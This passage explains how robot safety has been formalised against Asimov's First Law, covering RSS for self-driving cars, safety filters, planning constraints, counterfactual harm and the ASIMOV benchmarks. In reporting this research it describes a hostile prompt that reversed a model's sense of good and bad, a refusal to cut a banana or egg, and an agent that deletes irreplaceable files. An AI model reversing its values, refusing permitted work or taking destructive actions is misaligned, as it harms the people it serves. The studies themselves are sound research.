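The result depends heavily on the numbers that go in. This table changes one assumption at a time from the example above.

| Changed assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 29.35 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 34.35 m |
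| Front car can stop instantly | 54.35 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.75 m |

A car that keeps the 29.35-metre gap could still hit the car ahead at about 7 m/s (25 km/h), without breaking a rule, if the car ahead has unusually good brakes. The rear car's software cannot detect how good those brakes are.

Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would remove this danger, but the road would carry far fewer cars. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap, one lane carries about 2,100 cars an hour with the original numbers and about 1,200 with the cautious ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off and wanted regulators to set the values. A regulator who set them would be deciding how much risk is tolerable, much as the committee on robot contact did when it chose a pain threshold.

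#### People on foot

RSS treats pedestrians the same way, with different numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that somebody standing on a residential street might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. The person would move 50 cm, so a car has to be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. An adult who steps forward and notices the car will probably stay inside the circle. A child chasing a ball may not notice, and will be a metre away after one second if they keep accelerating.

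Where cars have priority, the assumptions are weaker still. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may drive at normal speed as though the person will stay on the pavement. The car must brake if the pedestrian steps out with enough distance left, but under RSS it is not responsible for a collision if the distance is too short. A car may also drive as though nobody will dash out from behind a parked vehicle.

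Drivers make the same assumptions every day, and traffic could hardly move without them. But some people cross on red, just as some factory workers climb over rails, and car designers can predict that they will. A car can therefore satisfy RSS and still break the no-injury clause.

#### Critics of RSS and its later use

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) is the main critique of the numbers. It found that road conditions vary so much, and a car's estimates of them are so uncertain, that it is hard to guarantee safety and still leave the car enough freedom to drive. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies of real traffic in which values matching average drivers were too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

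RSS also covers only decisions, and a car can decide correctly from false information. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot be guaranteed to obey even the first rule if its sensors miss the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues planned to handle such errors separately, with independent sensing systems that back each other up, but these systems can still fail together.

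Another objection, raised in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), is that RSS can blame a car for departing from the prescribed response even when doing so helped other road users. A court might judge such a case differently.

Researchers still use RSS widely, though often for assessment. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing self-driving software, uses RSS to separate the crashes a car could have avoided from those it could not. It first removes the safety margins, because too many manageable situations would count as dangerous under the standard distances. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules from the viewpoint of one car only, since nobody controls the others.

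Some recent work replaces the fixed numbers with estimates. *SafeCast* (2025) infers how hard the surrounding vehicles can brake and accelerate from their recent movements, which makes its predictions less cautious. But a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard. The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than B, and past behaviour cannot establish that.

### Human behaviour as a premise

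Each of these proofs shows that if people behave within certain limits, the robot will not cause a certain kind of injury, but the limits differ from proof to proof.

| Guarantee | What people have to do |
|---|---|
| No collision ever | Move exactly as the robot predicts, without end |
| Robot at rest in any collision | Stay below a maximum speed |
| Room for others to stop as well | Also react and brake as quickly as the designer assumed |
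| Car never responsible for a crash | Brake, accelerate and cross the road within reasonable limits |

A proof of safety assumes that people will not make some of the errors designers set out to protect them from. The least restrictive assumption is a maximum speed for people, because the guarantee then holds regardless of why someone is near the robot. It covers a worker who forgot to put the robot on hold, one who climbed the fence and one who had permission to enter, as long as they walk. It fails only for someone who moves faster than the limit, such as by running or throwing out an arm during a fall.

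RSS has a different kind of condition, which excludes some physically easy behaviour because it is unreasonable. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes reachability methods for traffic that similarly exclude any movement for which the other driver would be solely to blame. A robot designed with such a method can keep up with traffic, but the proof does not cover cases where somebody else makes a serious mistake.

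A proof can assume wider limits on how people move if the robot has more space and time. A cleaning robot in an empty hall at night could allow for sprinters with little delay, since it would rarely meet anyone. In a hospital corridor, the same allowance would keep it stopped for most of the day. A lighter robot faces less of this trade-off because its designer can permit gentle contact and prove a limit on the force instead.

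### Robots run by learned models

The proofs so far concern controllers whose rules an engineer wrote. Many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These networks learn from examples, and nobody can list in advance everything they might do. *VLPSA* (2026) notes that such models have no formal guarantee of safety.

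Researchers therefore write proofs about a *safety filter*, a separate program between the model and the motors. *VLSA* (2025) uses a common design. It encloses the robot's hand and each obstacle in an ellipsoid, an egg-like shape that is easy to calculate with. A function h is positive while the shapes are apart and zero at the edge of the safe region. When the model proposes a movement, the filter makes the smallest change that keeps h from becoming negative. The proof does not depend on what the model proposes, so it still holds when the model is badly wrong.

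The proof in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) depends on the ellipsoids used to represent objects, and it covers only the robot's hand, so the elbow could still hit somebody. The method treats the surroundings as rigid objects, fitting the ellipsoids at the start of the task and then tracking them, but a person changes shape when stretching out an arm. If no safe movement exists, the filter triggers an emergency stop, which may come too late when a person is moving towards the robot. VLPSA extends the protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding, and gives conditions under which the robot is guaranteed to avoid moving obstacles too.

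*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that when a filter corrects the robot to protect people, it may also put the robot in a position that never occurred in its training examples, where the model may perform badly. The paper proposes training the model on more varied examples. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) instead has the filter slow the robot along the path the model has chosen. The filter uses reachability analysis either to stop the robot before a possible contact or to keep its kinetic energy below the threshold for pain and injury.

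*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) tested the energy approach on a learned robot in a working factory. The analysis allowed contact energies of 0.49 joules for the hand and 1.6 joules for the chest, and the robot stayed within both limits when it slowed to 70% of its normal speed near people. The paper treated the hands, arms and torso as the parts most likely to come near the robot, and left the head and face out of the evaluation. Workers do lean over a machine to see what it is doing, though. To meet the limit for the head as well, the robot would have had to slow to about 43% of its normal speed, making it almost 40% slower whenever someone was close.

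## Telling a robot what counts as harm

A robot can stay within every force limit and still cause a serious accident. It might leave a pan on a lit stove and go to clean the bathroom, or place a kitchen knife gently in a small child's hand. Neither action involves a collision, so a proof that the robot never hits anyone would not rule them out. Avoiding them requires knowing the dangers of stoves and knives and how children tend to behave. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls this *semantic safety*. Its other examples include serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

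### Where a literal ban fails

A surgical robot that obeyed the no-injury clause literally could not make the first incision, because a cut is an injury. The patient might then die of something the operation would have cured. A self-driving car has the same problem when it brakes hard to avoid a crash. The jolt may give a passenger whiplash, and the clause makes no exception for an injury that prevents a worse one.

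Read literally, the clause also permits too much. If a robot hands a child a knife, the child does the cutting, so the robot has arguably injured nobody. Widening "injure" to include every consequence of the robot's actions could rule out almost any action, because a long enough chain of events can connect it to an injury. A robot that delivers a ladder, for example, contributes to any later fall from it. Somebody therefore has to specify which consequences count as harm, in a form a machine can use.

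### Constraints on a planning program

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn the First Law into conditions that a computer could check. In their main example, someone orders a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

Weld and Etzioni worked with *planners*, programs that hold a list of facts about the world and a list of possible actions with their effects. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes the user's goal true. To keep it from doing harm, Weld and Etzioni had it accept any plan that reached the goal without breaking certain constraints. A planner could instead score every possible state of the world and look for the best plan, but in the worst case it would have to examine every possible plan.

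The stronger of their two constraints is *dont-disturb*. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, after each of its actions,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

- W₀ is the description of the world before the plan starts.
- Wⱼ is the description after action number j.
- Cθ is the condition C applied to particular objects, such as one file or one burner.
- ⊨ means that the condition follows from the description.

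If condition C held for an object at the start, it must still hold after every action. Suppose C is "the burner is off or someone is attending it". A robot that lights a burner has to turn it off before leaving the kitchen, unless someone else is attending it. But if a person had already left another burner on and walked away, the robot would not have to do anything about it.

Constraints that only forbid actions cannot contradict one another, because a robot can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. Rules that require a condition to stay true for some period can conflict, and no general procedure can always determine whether they do.

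The weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only after the last action:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Here Wₙ is the final state, G is the user's goal and ¬ means "not". A robot may open a drawer while it works but has to close it afterwards, unless the user asked for it to be open.

Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's orders and restore below them. An agent refuses an order that it can obey only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but it obeys an order that would only leave a mess it cannot clear up. Since a robot cannot undo a broken bone, a rule against injury would have to be a dont-disturb constraint, which would rank it above orders, as in Asimov's laws.

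#### The deleted file, step by step

To protect the files, Weld and Etzioni used this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

It means that every file f must either have a copy on backup tape or still exist. Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex to free some space. Before adding this action to the plan, it works out when the action would break the constraint. The answer is "when paper.tex is not on tape". The planner then has four possible repairs:

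1. *Disavow.* If the action's effect was already true at the start, the action does no damage. This does not apply, because paper.tex exists.
2. *Confront.* If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition is false. This does not apply either, because deletion always removes the file.
3. *Evade.* The planner can add a step that keeps the constraint true in another way. Here it can copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
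4. *Refuse.* The planner can drop the action and look for another way to free space.

So the agent either backs the file up first or leaves it alone. Confronting would be useful for a robot that closes drawers. Closing a drawer crushes a finger only if one is in the gap, so the planner would add the goal that the gap be clear when the drawer closes.

Each check is fast, since the time it takes grows only with the number of effects the action has multiplied by the length of the constraint. The whole search may still take longer, because ruling out the easy plans can force the planner to look much further for a safe one.

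#### The assumptions behind it

The method depends on three assumptions that were standard in planning research at the time: the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, its actions have entirely predictable effects, and nothing else changes the world. These are reasonable for a disk that nobody else is using, but all three are false in a family kitchen. A robot may put a knife on the counter while the room is empty without breaking any constraint, and a child may then come in and pick it up. The planner never checks for this because the child's action is not in the plan.

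Weld and Etzioni did not claim that their method was the right way to formalise the First Law, and they said the most important open problem was to weaken these assumptions. Their method also does not cover preventing harm caused by other people, which they left as a possible extension.

Researchers still build systems that check each action before a robot carries it out. *LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must not mix, into checks that pass, modify or block an action. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) applies legal rules to a learned model's prediction of what an action will do. This check can fail when the prediction is wrong. In one example, the model predicts that a cube will stop in a permitted square, but the robot pushes it into the forbidden centre.

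A dont-disturb constraint that protects skin forbids the surgical robot from making any incision, even to save a life, and better predictions would not change that. A programmer could write exceptions for surgery, injections and emergency braking, but would have to think of each one in advance.

### Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise

A more general solution is to say that an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Philosophers call this the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm. By this definition, a successful operation does no harm despite the cut, and neither does an action that causes whiplash but prevents a fatal crash. Asimov's Robbie also did no harm to the girl he saved from the tractor.

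Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. The harm done by an action a that led to outcome y is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

- y* is an outcome that might have followed if the agent had taken some *default action* instead, such as doing nothing.
- P(y* | a, y) is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened.
- U measures how well off the person is.

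The sum runs over every possible y*. The "max" counts only the cases where the person would have been better off under the default, so benefits in other cases cannot cancel the harm.

#### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

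| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 200 | 200 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Average harm per patient | 0 | 0.1 |

A program that scores treatments only by survival rate would rate the two equally. Richens and colleagues point out that doctors systematically favour the first because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, and their formula accounts for this difference.

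To give a machine this preference, they subtract λh from its score for each outcome, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. With survival worth 1 and λ set to 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. For any finite λ, a large enough benefit still outweighs some harm. A rule of "never" would need an infinite λ, and the machine would then reject any action that might leave someone worse off than the default. It could always comply by taking the default action, which by definition does no harm, so if the default is to keep still, a robot could follow the rule by never moving.

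The harm figure also depends on whether the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, which nobody can observe because no patient is both treated and untreated. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the treatment kills patients regardless of whether they would have recovered. If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, the harm would be 0, and if it killed only those who would have recovered, the harm would be 0.2. The survival statistics would be identical in all three cases, so the machine needs a causal model of how the treatment works to choose among them. A kitchen robot would likewise need a causal model of how stoves can injure children.

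### Choosing the baseline

Whether the formula counts an action as harmful can depend on the default action used for comparison. Suppose a care robot gives a patient half the prescribed dose of a medicine. The patient is better off than with no medicine but worse off than with the full dose. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing with a placebo when measuring a drug's harm, and with standard clinical practice when judging negligence.

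*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaced the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being. An event harms someone if it causes their outcome to be worse than this level. People may disagree about the right default, which Beckers and colleagues see as an advantage because it shows what a dispute is about. In their example, a hospital's software misses an operable brain tumour, though it is more accurate than doctors overall. The family compares the patient's death with what would probably have happened if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital might reply that using the software is the best policy, so the fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

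In one example, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. The car's driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the car does not alert him and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Doing nothing would have injured Bob and the other driver much more severely. Bob argues that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. The car did not harm Bob compared with doing nothing, but it did compared with alerting him, if he is right about his driving. The formula does not determine which comparison passengers are entitled to, so a person has to decide beforehand.

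#### Harm that would have happened anyway

Comparing what happened with what would have happened if the robot had not acted also fails when something else would have caused the same harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have attacked the camp and killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so the comparison shows no harm, yet the drone plainly harmed them.

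Their solution uses a more careful definition of cause. An action, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome if the alternative would have led to a different one. Certain other facts can be held as they actually were when applying this test. The rebels did not kill anyone, and if that fact is held fixed, the refugees would have survived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues also recognised that their basic formula covers only simple situations, and gave a version for more complicated ones that takes account of how the outcome came about.

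#### Harm by omission

If keeping still is the default action, the basic formula always assigns it zero harm, even when the robot stands beside a burning pan. Richens and colleagues noted that Asimov's wording is ambiguous, since allowing people to come to harm could mean causing the harm or merely failing to help.

Beckers and colleagues answer that the absence of an action can be a cause. In their example, someone promises to water a neighbour's plants but does not, and this causes the plants to die. Whether it also harms the neighbour depends on the default. A default that took account of promises could distinguish this person from a stranger who also didn't water the plants. A robot's default could depend on the job it was given.

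Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with ideas that raise fewer problems. Their definition handles many of the puzzles that led him to this view, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends it to measure how much harm occurred. But the definition still needs a causal model, a utility for each outcome and a default, and a household robot would need all three for thousands of situations that nobody has written down.

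### Written rules and language models

In 2009, roboticists explained why they could not build Asimov's laws into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models offer a way around this problem because they have learned a great deal of common sense from text. A programmer can now put the laws, as written, into a model's instructions and ask whether a proposed action breaks them.

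Sermanet and colleagues call such a set of written rules a *robot constitution*. To test constitutions, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of situations and instructions with questions about whether each instruction is undesirable. For one part, they started with harmless photographs from robots and from people wearing head-mounted cameras. A model suggested a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene. For another part, the model turned 2023 cases reported by American hospital emergency departments into situations just before an injury, such as a man about to slice carrots on a mandoline without its guard. People then labelled 1,140 of the test instructions.

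The same process produced rules such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being", which came from the picture with the chainsaw. A program merged thousands of these rules, dropping those that overlapped or raised ethical problems. It then generated situations in which a rule gave a bad result and rewrote the rule to cover them. For Asimov's First Law, it generated the life-saving operation and added an exception for minimising harm.

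*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used fiction in a similar way. A language model recalled decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly novels, films and television but also some scientific books. It described each situation and added better and worse alternatives to what the machine did. The test set covers 51 questions from six works, including "Runaround" and *The Terminator*. Three people labelled the answers, and the main results use only the 189 on which all three agreed. The machines' decisions in the stories matched the human labels 21.2% of the time.

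### How Asimov's laws scored

Both projects tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without rules. They also used a hostile prompt to instruct the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying any constitution it was given. This table gives the percentage of answers that matched the human labels.

| Rules | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, hostile | SciFi, normal | SciFi, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
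| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction, amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Asimov's laws did better than no rules in every column, but part of the gain may come from how the researchers worded the question. They asked whether an instruction was undesirable when the model had no rules, but when it had rules they asked whether the instruction violated them, which is a clearer question. In the normal ASIMOV test, the laws added only 1.5 percentage points.

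For hospital injuries alone, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. The injury test has only 163 human labels, so each change amounts to a few answers. Gemini's best result was 94.7%, with a short generated constitution called Robot-Constitution-6.

The laws probably scored well because the model did not apply them literally. A three-word constitution, "Do no harm", scored 86.3% in the normal ASIMOV test, slightly more than the Three Laws. Those words don't mention that a wet floor needs a warning sign, so that information must already have been in the model. Sermanet and colleagues suspected that high scores for short constitutions reflect the model more than the rules. The hostile test supports this, because vague rules protected much less well than long, specific ones when the prompt reversed what the model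 treated as good and bad. But the long constitution in the table has about 309,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and slows the model down.

Amendments did not reliably help. The amended Three Laws had the best normal score on science fiction but did worse than the originals in the other three columns. An exception for minimising harm lets a surgeon operate, but a hostile or confused model could also use it to justify injuring someone.

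Common sense can fail too. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution correctly rejected using a knife on a hand. It also rejected cutting a banana, because one of its rules protected fragile items, and cutting an egg, because it classed the egg as a living thing. These refusals are harmless, but a robot's owner may soon look for a way to switch the rules off, as factory workers do with inconvenient safety guards.

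### From questions to actions

A model that answers written questions well may do worse when it has to act on what a camera shows. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this with a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, on the leading models of September 2025:

- Given a written scene, the three largest models named the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average.
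- The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. In one scene, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the model has to judge the effect of pointing at him and telling her.
- When the scenes were short videos, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.
- Given the limits of a particular robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked to point to objects it could handle, models broke the limits in between 38.6% and 75% of cases.

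Jindal and colleagues improved the last result by training a robotics model on just 200 more examples that spelled out the reasoning. It then broke the limits less often than any of the other models. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem because robots often need a small, fast model on board.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It is for robots in which one model plans the task and delegates the movements to another. The test measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that the new planning model stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. It also reported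 that the model's average error in finding the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, was 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to overfill a cup that somebody is holding.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. Passing it does not certify the whole robot or determine what the robot may do at a particular site. Even if a model rules out mixing bleach and acid, someone must still tell it which unlabelled bottle holds the acid.

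*Inspect Robots* (October 2026) put six recent models in control of a two-armed robot and measured how often they refused four unsafe instructions, with 20 trials of each. Even if a model refused an instruction all 20 times, its true failure rate on that instruction could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### What a score below 100% means for "never"

The 128-rule constitution that did best overall on ASIMOV, made from the altered photographs, scored 87.7% in the normal test, so the model disagreed with people on about one instruction in eight. A robot would not make mistakes that often in a home, since the benchmark favours difficult cases and some of the errors are needless refusals. But engineers require a far lower error rate from a safeguard. A household robot might make ten judgements an hour that could injure someone if they were wrong. To match the performance level d required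 of industrial safeguards, it could wrongly allow a dangerous action no more than once in ten million judgements. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million labelled test cases without such an error.

A second model can check the first. Sermanet and colleagues tested this on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command. With several constitutions, the checker got all seven right. But a checker that is wrong a third of the time would do the same in about 6% of such tests. Two models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes.

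Even a perfect score would only show that the model agreed with the people who labelled the answers. In the science-fiction test, the three raters did not all agree on more than a quarter of the answers, and the main results leave those out. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that no perfect constitution exists, because nobody can foresee every consequence of an action or every situation a rule will apply to.

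Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature that stops a robot when people approach as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model in healthcare, transport or any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death or injury.

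## The duty to prevent harm through inaction

Suppose a worker reaches into a running press to free a stuck part while a robot stands next to the emergency stop button. The no-injury clause lets the robot carry on with its job, because the robot is not about to injure anybody. The inaction clause requires it to press the button, and most people would want it to. This half of the First Law appeals to anyone who wants machines to allow for human error, since it would also protect people from mistakes that do not involve the robot, such as leaving a stove on or taking the wrong pills.

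The inaction clause is difficult for a designer to implement because it has no limits. It covers every person at any distance and every kind of harm, whether the danger is a second or ten years away.

### A duty that never ends

The philosopher James Moor pointed out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that robots built as servants might have to roam the world preventing harm. Asimov's laws rank obeying orders below the First Law, so even a slim chance of preventing an injury outweighs any amount of housework. In a large city, someone is always about to choke or step in front of a bus, and a robot that stays home washing dishes does nothing to prevent it.

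Even a robot that never left one flat would have to decide how often to look for danger. Suppose a care robot needs one minute to check on its owner. If it checks every ten minutes, it spends a tenth of its time checking, and the owner may lie on the floor for nearly ten minutes after a fall. If it checks every two minutes, it spends half its time checking. The clause gives no reason to stop there, because more frequent checks would always find some falls sooner. Weld and Etzioni warned in 1994 that an agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

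Weld and Etzioni called an agent *vigilant* if it prevents people from harming themselves, and sketched a way to program this. Their constraints restricted only the agent's own actions, but a programmer could add a term specifying whose actions to restrict. If the term were "Sam", the agent would also try to stop Sam from breaking the constraint and would clean up after him. If it were "everyone", the agent would do this for everybody. But because the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, it can't tell when they have finished, and might put away a cook's knife halfway through a recipe. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find vigilance "extremely annoying". Their example of a simple form that already existed was the prompt to confirm that you really want to delete all your files.

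#### People's right to take risks

Moor also observed that a robot assistant might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk. A robot that followed the inaction clause strictly would hide a smoker's cigarettes and lock up a climber's ropes. The owner could not order it to stop, because the First Law takes priority over orders.

An exception for risks that people choose would cover the climber, but it is hard to apply to human error. The worker reaching into the press would probably also say that everything was fine. To tell a chosen risk from a mistake, the robot has to know what the person believes about the danger.

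In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. A robot could likewise warn people whenever there is time and use force only when there is not. It would still need to judge how certain the danger is, and its owner would soon ignore it if it warned about every possible danger.

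### "Little Lost Robot"

Asimov explored what happens without the inaction clause in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Researchers at a space station sometimes work near radiation that is harmless to them if they are quick. Their robots cannot ignore even this small risk, so they keep rushing in to pull the researchers out, and the radiation wrecks the robots. The management quietly orders some robots with only the no-injury clause. When an irritated researcher tells one of these, Nestor 10, to get lost, it hides among 62 identical-looking ordinary robots.

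The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks such a robot could kill. According to LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot*, she argues that it could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, so letting go would not injure anyone. Once the weight was falling, failing to catch it would be inaction, which the robot's remaining law would not forbid.

A stricter no-injury clause could forbid the robot to release the weight, but useful robots constantly create dangers that they then have to control. A care robot that lifts a patient out of bed has to keep holding on, and a factory robot that swings a casting over a walkway has to finish the movement. For these robots, Calvin's argument supports a duty to control the dangers they create, which is much narrower than the inaction clause. This duty would stop Nestor 10 from letting the weight fall on someone, but wouldn't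 require it to enter the radiation to rescue the researchers.

The ordinary robots in the story also limit their duty. In one test, a weight falls towards a seated man, and the robots believe that electric cables between them and him would destroy them. They all stay where they are because Nestor 10 has persuaded them that being destroyed on the way would not save the man and might prevent them from rescuing someone else later.

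### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think that injuring someone is worse than failing to prevent the same injury. Philippa Foot defended a version of this view in 1967, in the essay that introduced the trolley problem. She distinguished *negative duties*, such as the duty not to injure people, from *positive duties* to help them, and argued that negative duties are generally stronger.

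Two cases from one of her later essays show the difference. In the first, rescuers driving to save five people from the tide leave behind one person who needs help elsewhere. In the second, one person is trapped on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over them. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people accept the rescue only in the first. The First Law forbids both injuring people and allowing them to come to harm through inaction, without ranking the two duties, so a robot driving the rescuers in the second case would break the law whether it drove on or stopped.

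In 1975, James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels argued that Jones is just as bad as Smith, so the distinction cannot matter in itself. Nestor 10 watching its weight fall would be much like Jones. Defenders of the distinction reply that two cases cannot show that it never matters. Jones wanted the child dead and could have saved him with almost no effort or risk, which is not true of most people who fail to help.

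Peter Singer (1972) argued that distance does not limit our moral duty to help. If we ought to pull a drowning child out of a nearby pond, we ought also to help a starving child abroad if the sacrifice is similar. On this view, the lack of limits in Asimov's clause is not a mistake, though Singer admitted that such a duty would drastically change people's lives.

Whichever philosophical view is right, designers have a practical reason to treat the duty to prevent harm differently from the duty not to cause it. A robot that stops after a false alarm usually wastes a few seconds, but one that grabs somebody may hurt a person who was safe. Suppose real emergencies occur once in 10,000 hours and false alarms once in 100 hours. A robot that responded to every alarm would then attempt 100 mistaken rescues for each real one. If one mistaken rescue in a hundred injured someone, the robot would cause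 about as many injuries as it had chances to prevent.

#### The house that would not evacuate

Strict limits on what a machine may do can also prevent a rescue. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes software for a smart home that could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The software followed the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits some actions with bad side effects but forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one.

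The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In one scenario, there was a fire in the house at night, and people needed the lights on to see their way out. The total of +9 favoured evacuation, but the software ruled it out because having the lights on was a bad effect that served as a means to safety.

The developers had not expected this and at first disagreed about how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to the escape. Few people asked to approve the original rules would have noticed the problem.

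### A robot that tries to rescue people

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built a simplified version of the inaction clause and tested it on e-pucks, which are simple wheeled robots. One robot, the rescuer, was programmed with the rule, and another played a human walking towards a hole that existed only in software. The researchers gave the hole's position to the rescuer but not to the robot playing the human, which drove straight ahead.

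The rescuer ran a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which the researchers called a *consequence engine*. While it moved, it repeated these steps:

1. It listed its possible next actions, such as standing still or turning right.
2. It simulated each action, along with the human's likely movement.
3. It scored the outcome for the human and for itself.
4. If the human was equally safe whatever it did, it chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the least bad outcome for the human.

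Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, give example scores of 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. With these scores, a robot that has the hole ahead of it and the human to its right would compare its actions like this:

| Robot's action | Outcome for robot | Outcome for human |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
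| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |

What happens to the human depends on what the robot does, so the robot turns right and risks a collision. The software on the real robots combined several such considerations into one weighted score. A robot with only the no-injury clause would have had to stand still or turn left.

According to Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), the rescuer robot succeeded in every run with one endangered human, played by a second robot. The rescuer left its route, headed off the second robot, then continued to its goal. This worked because the second robot was programmed to avoid collisions and swerved when the rescuer came close. A person looking at a phone might not swerve, and the rescuer would then have to block them physically or hit them.

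#### Two people in danger

The researchers then added a second robot playing a human, and arranged the start so that the rescuer would notice both at about the same time. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield thought there was clearly time to save one in the runs where it saved neither. In the videos, the rescuer started towards one, noticed the other, changed course and lost too much time.

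The rescuing robot kept no record of which human it had chosen to save. It compared its options again in each round, so when the two humans were in nearly equal danger, a small change in position could reverse the ranking. Winfield's team had left out a rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on one, and partly to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

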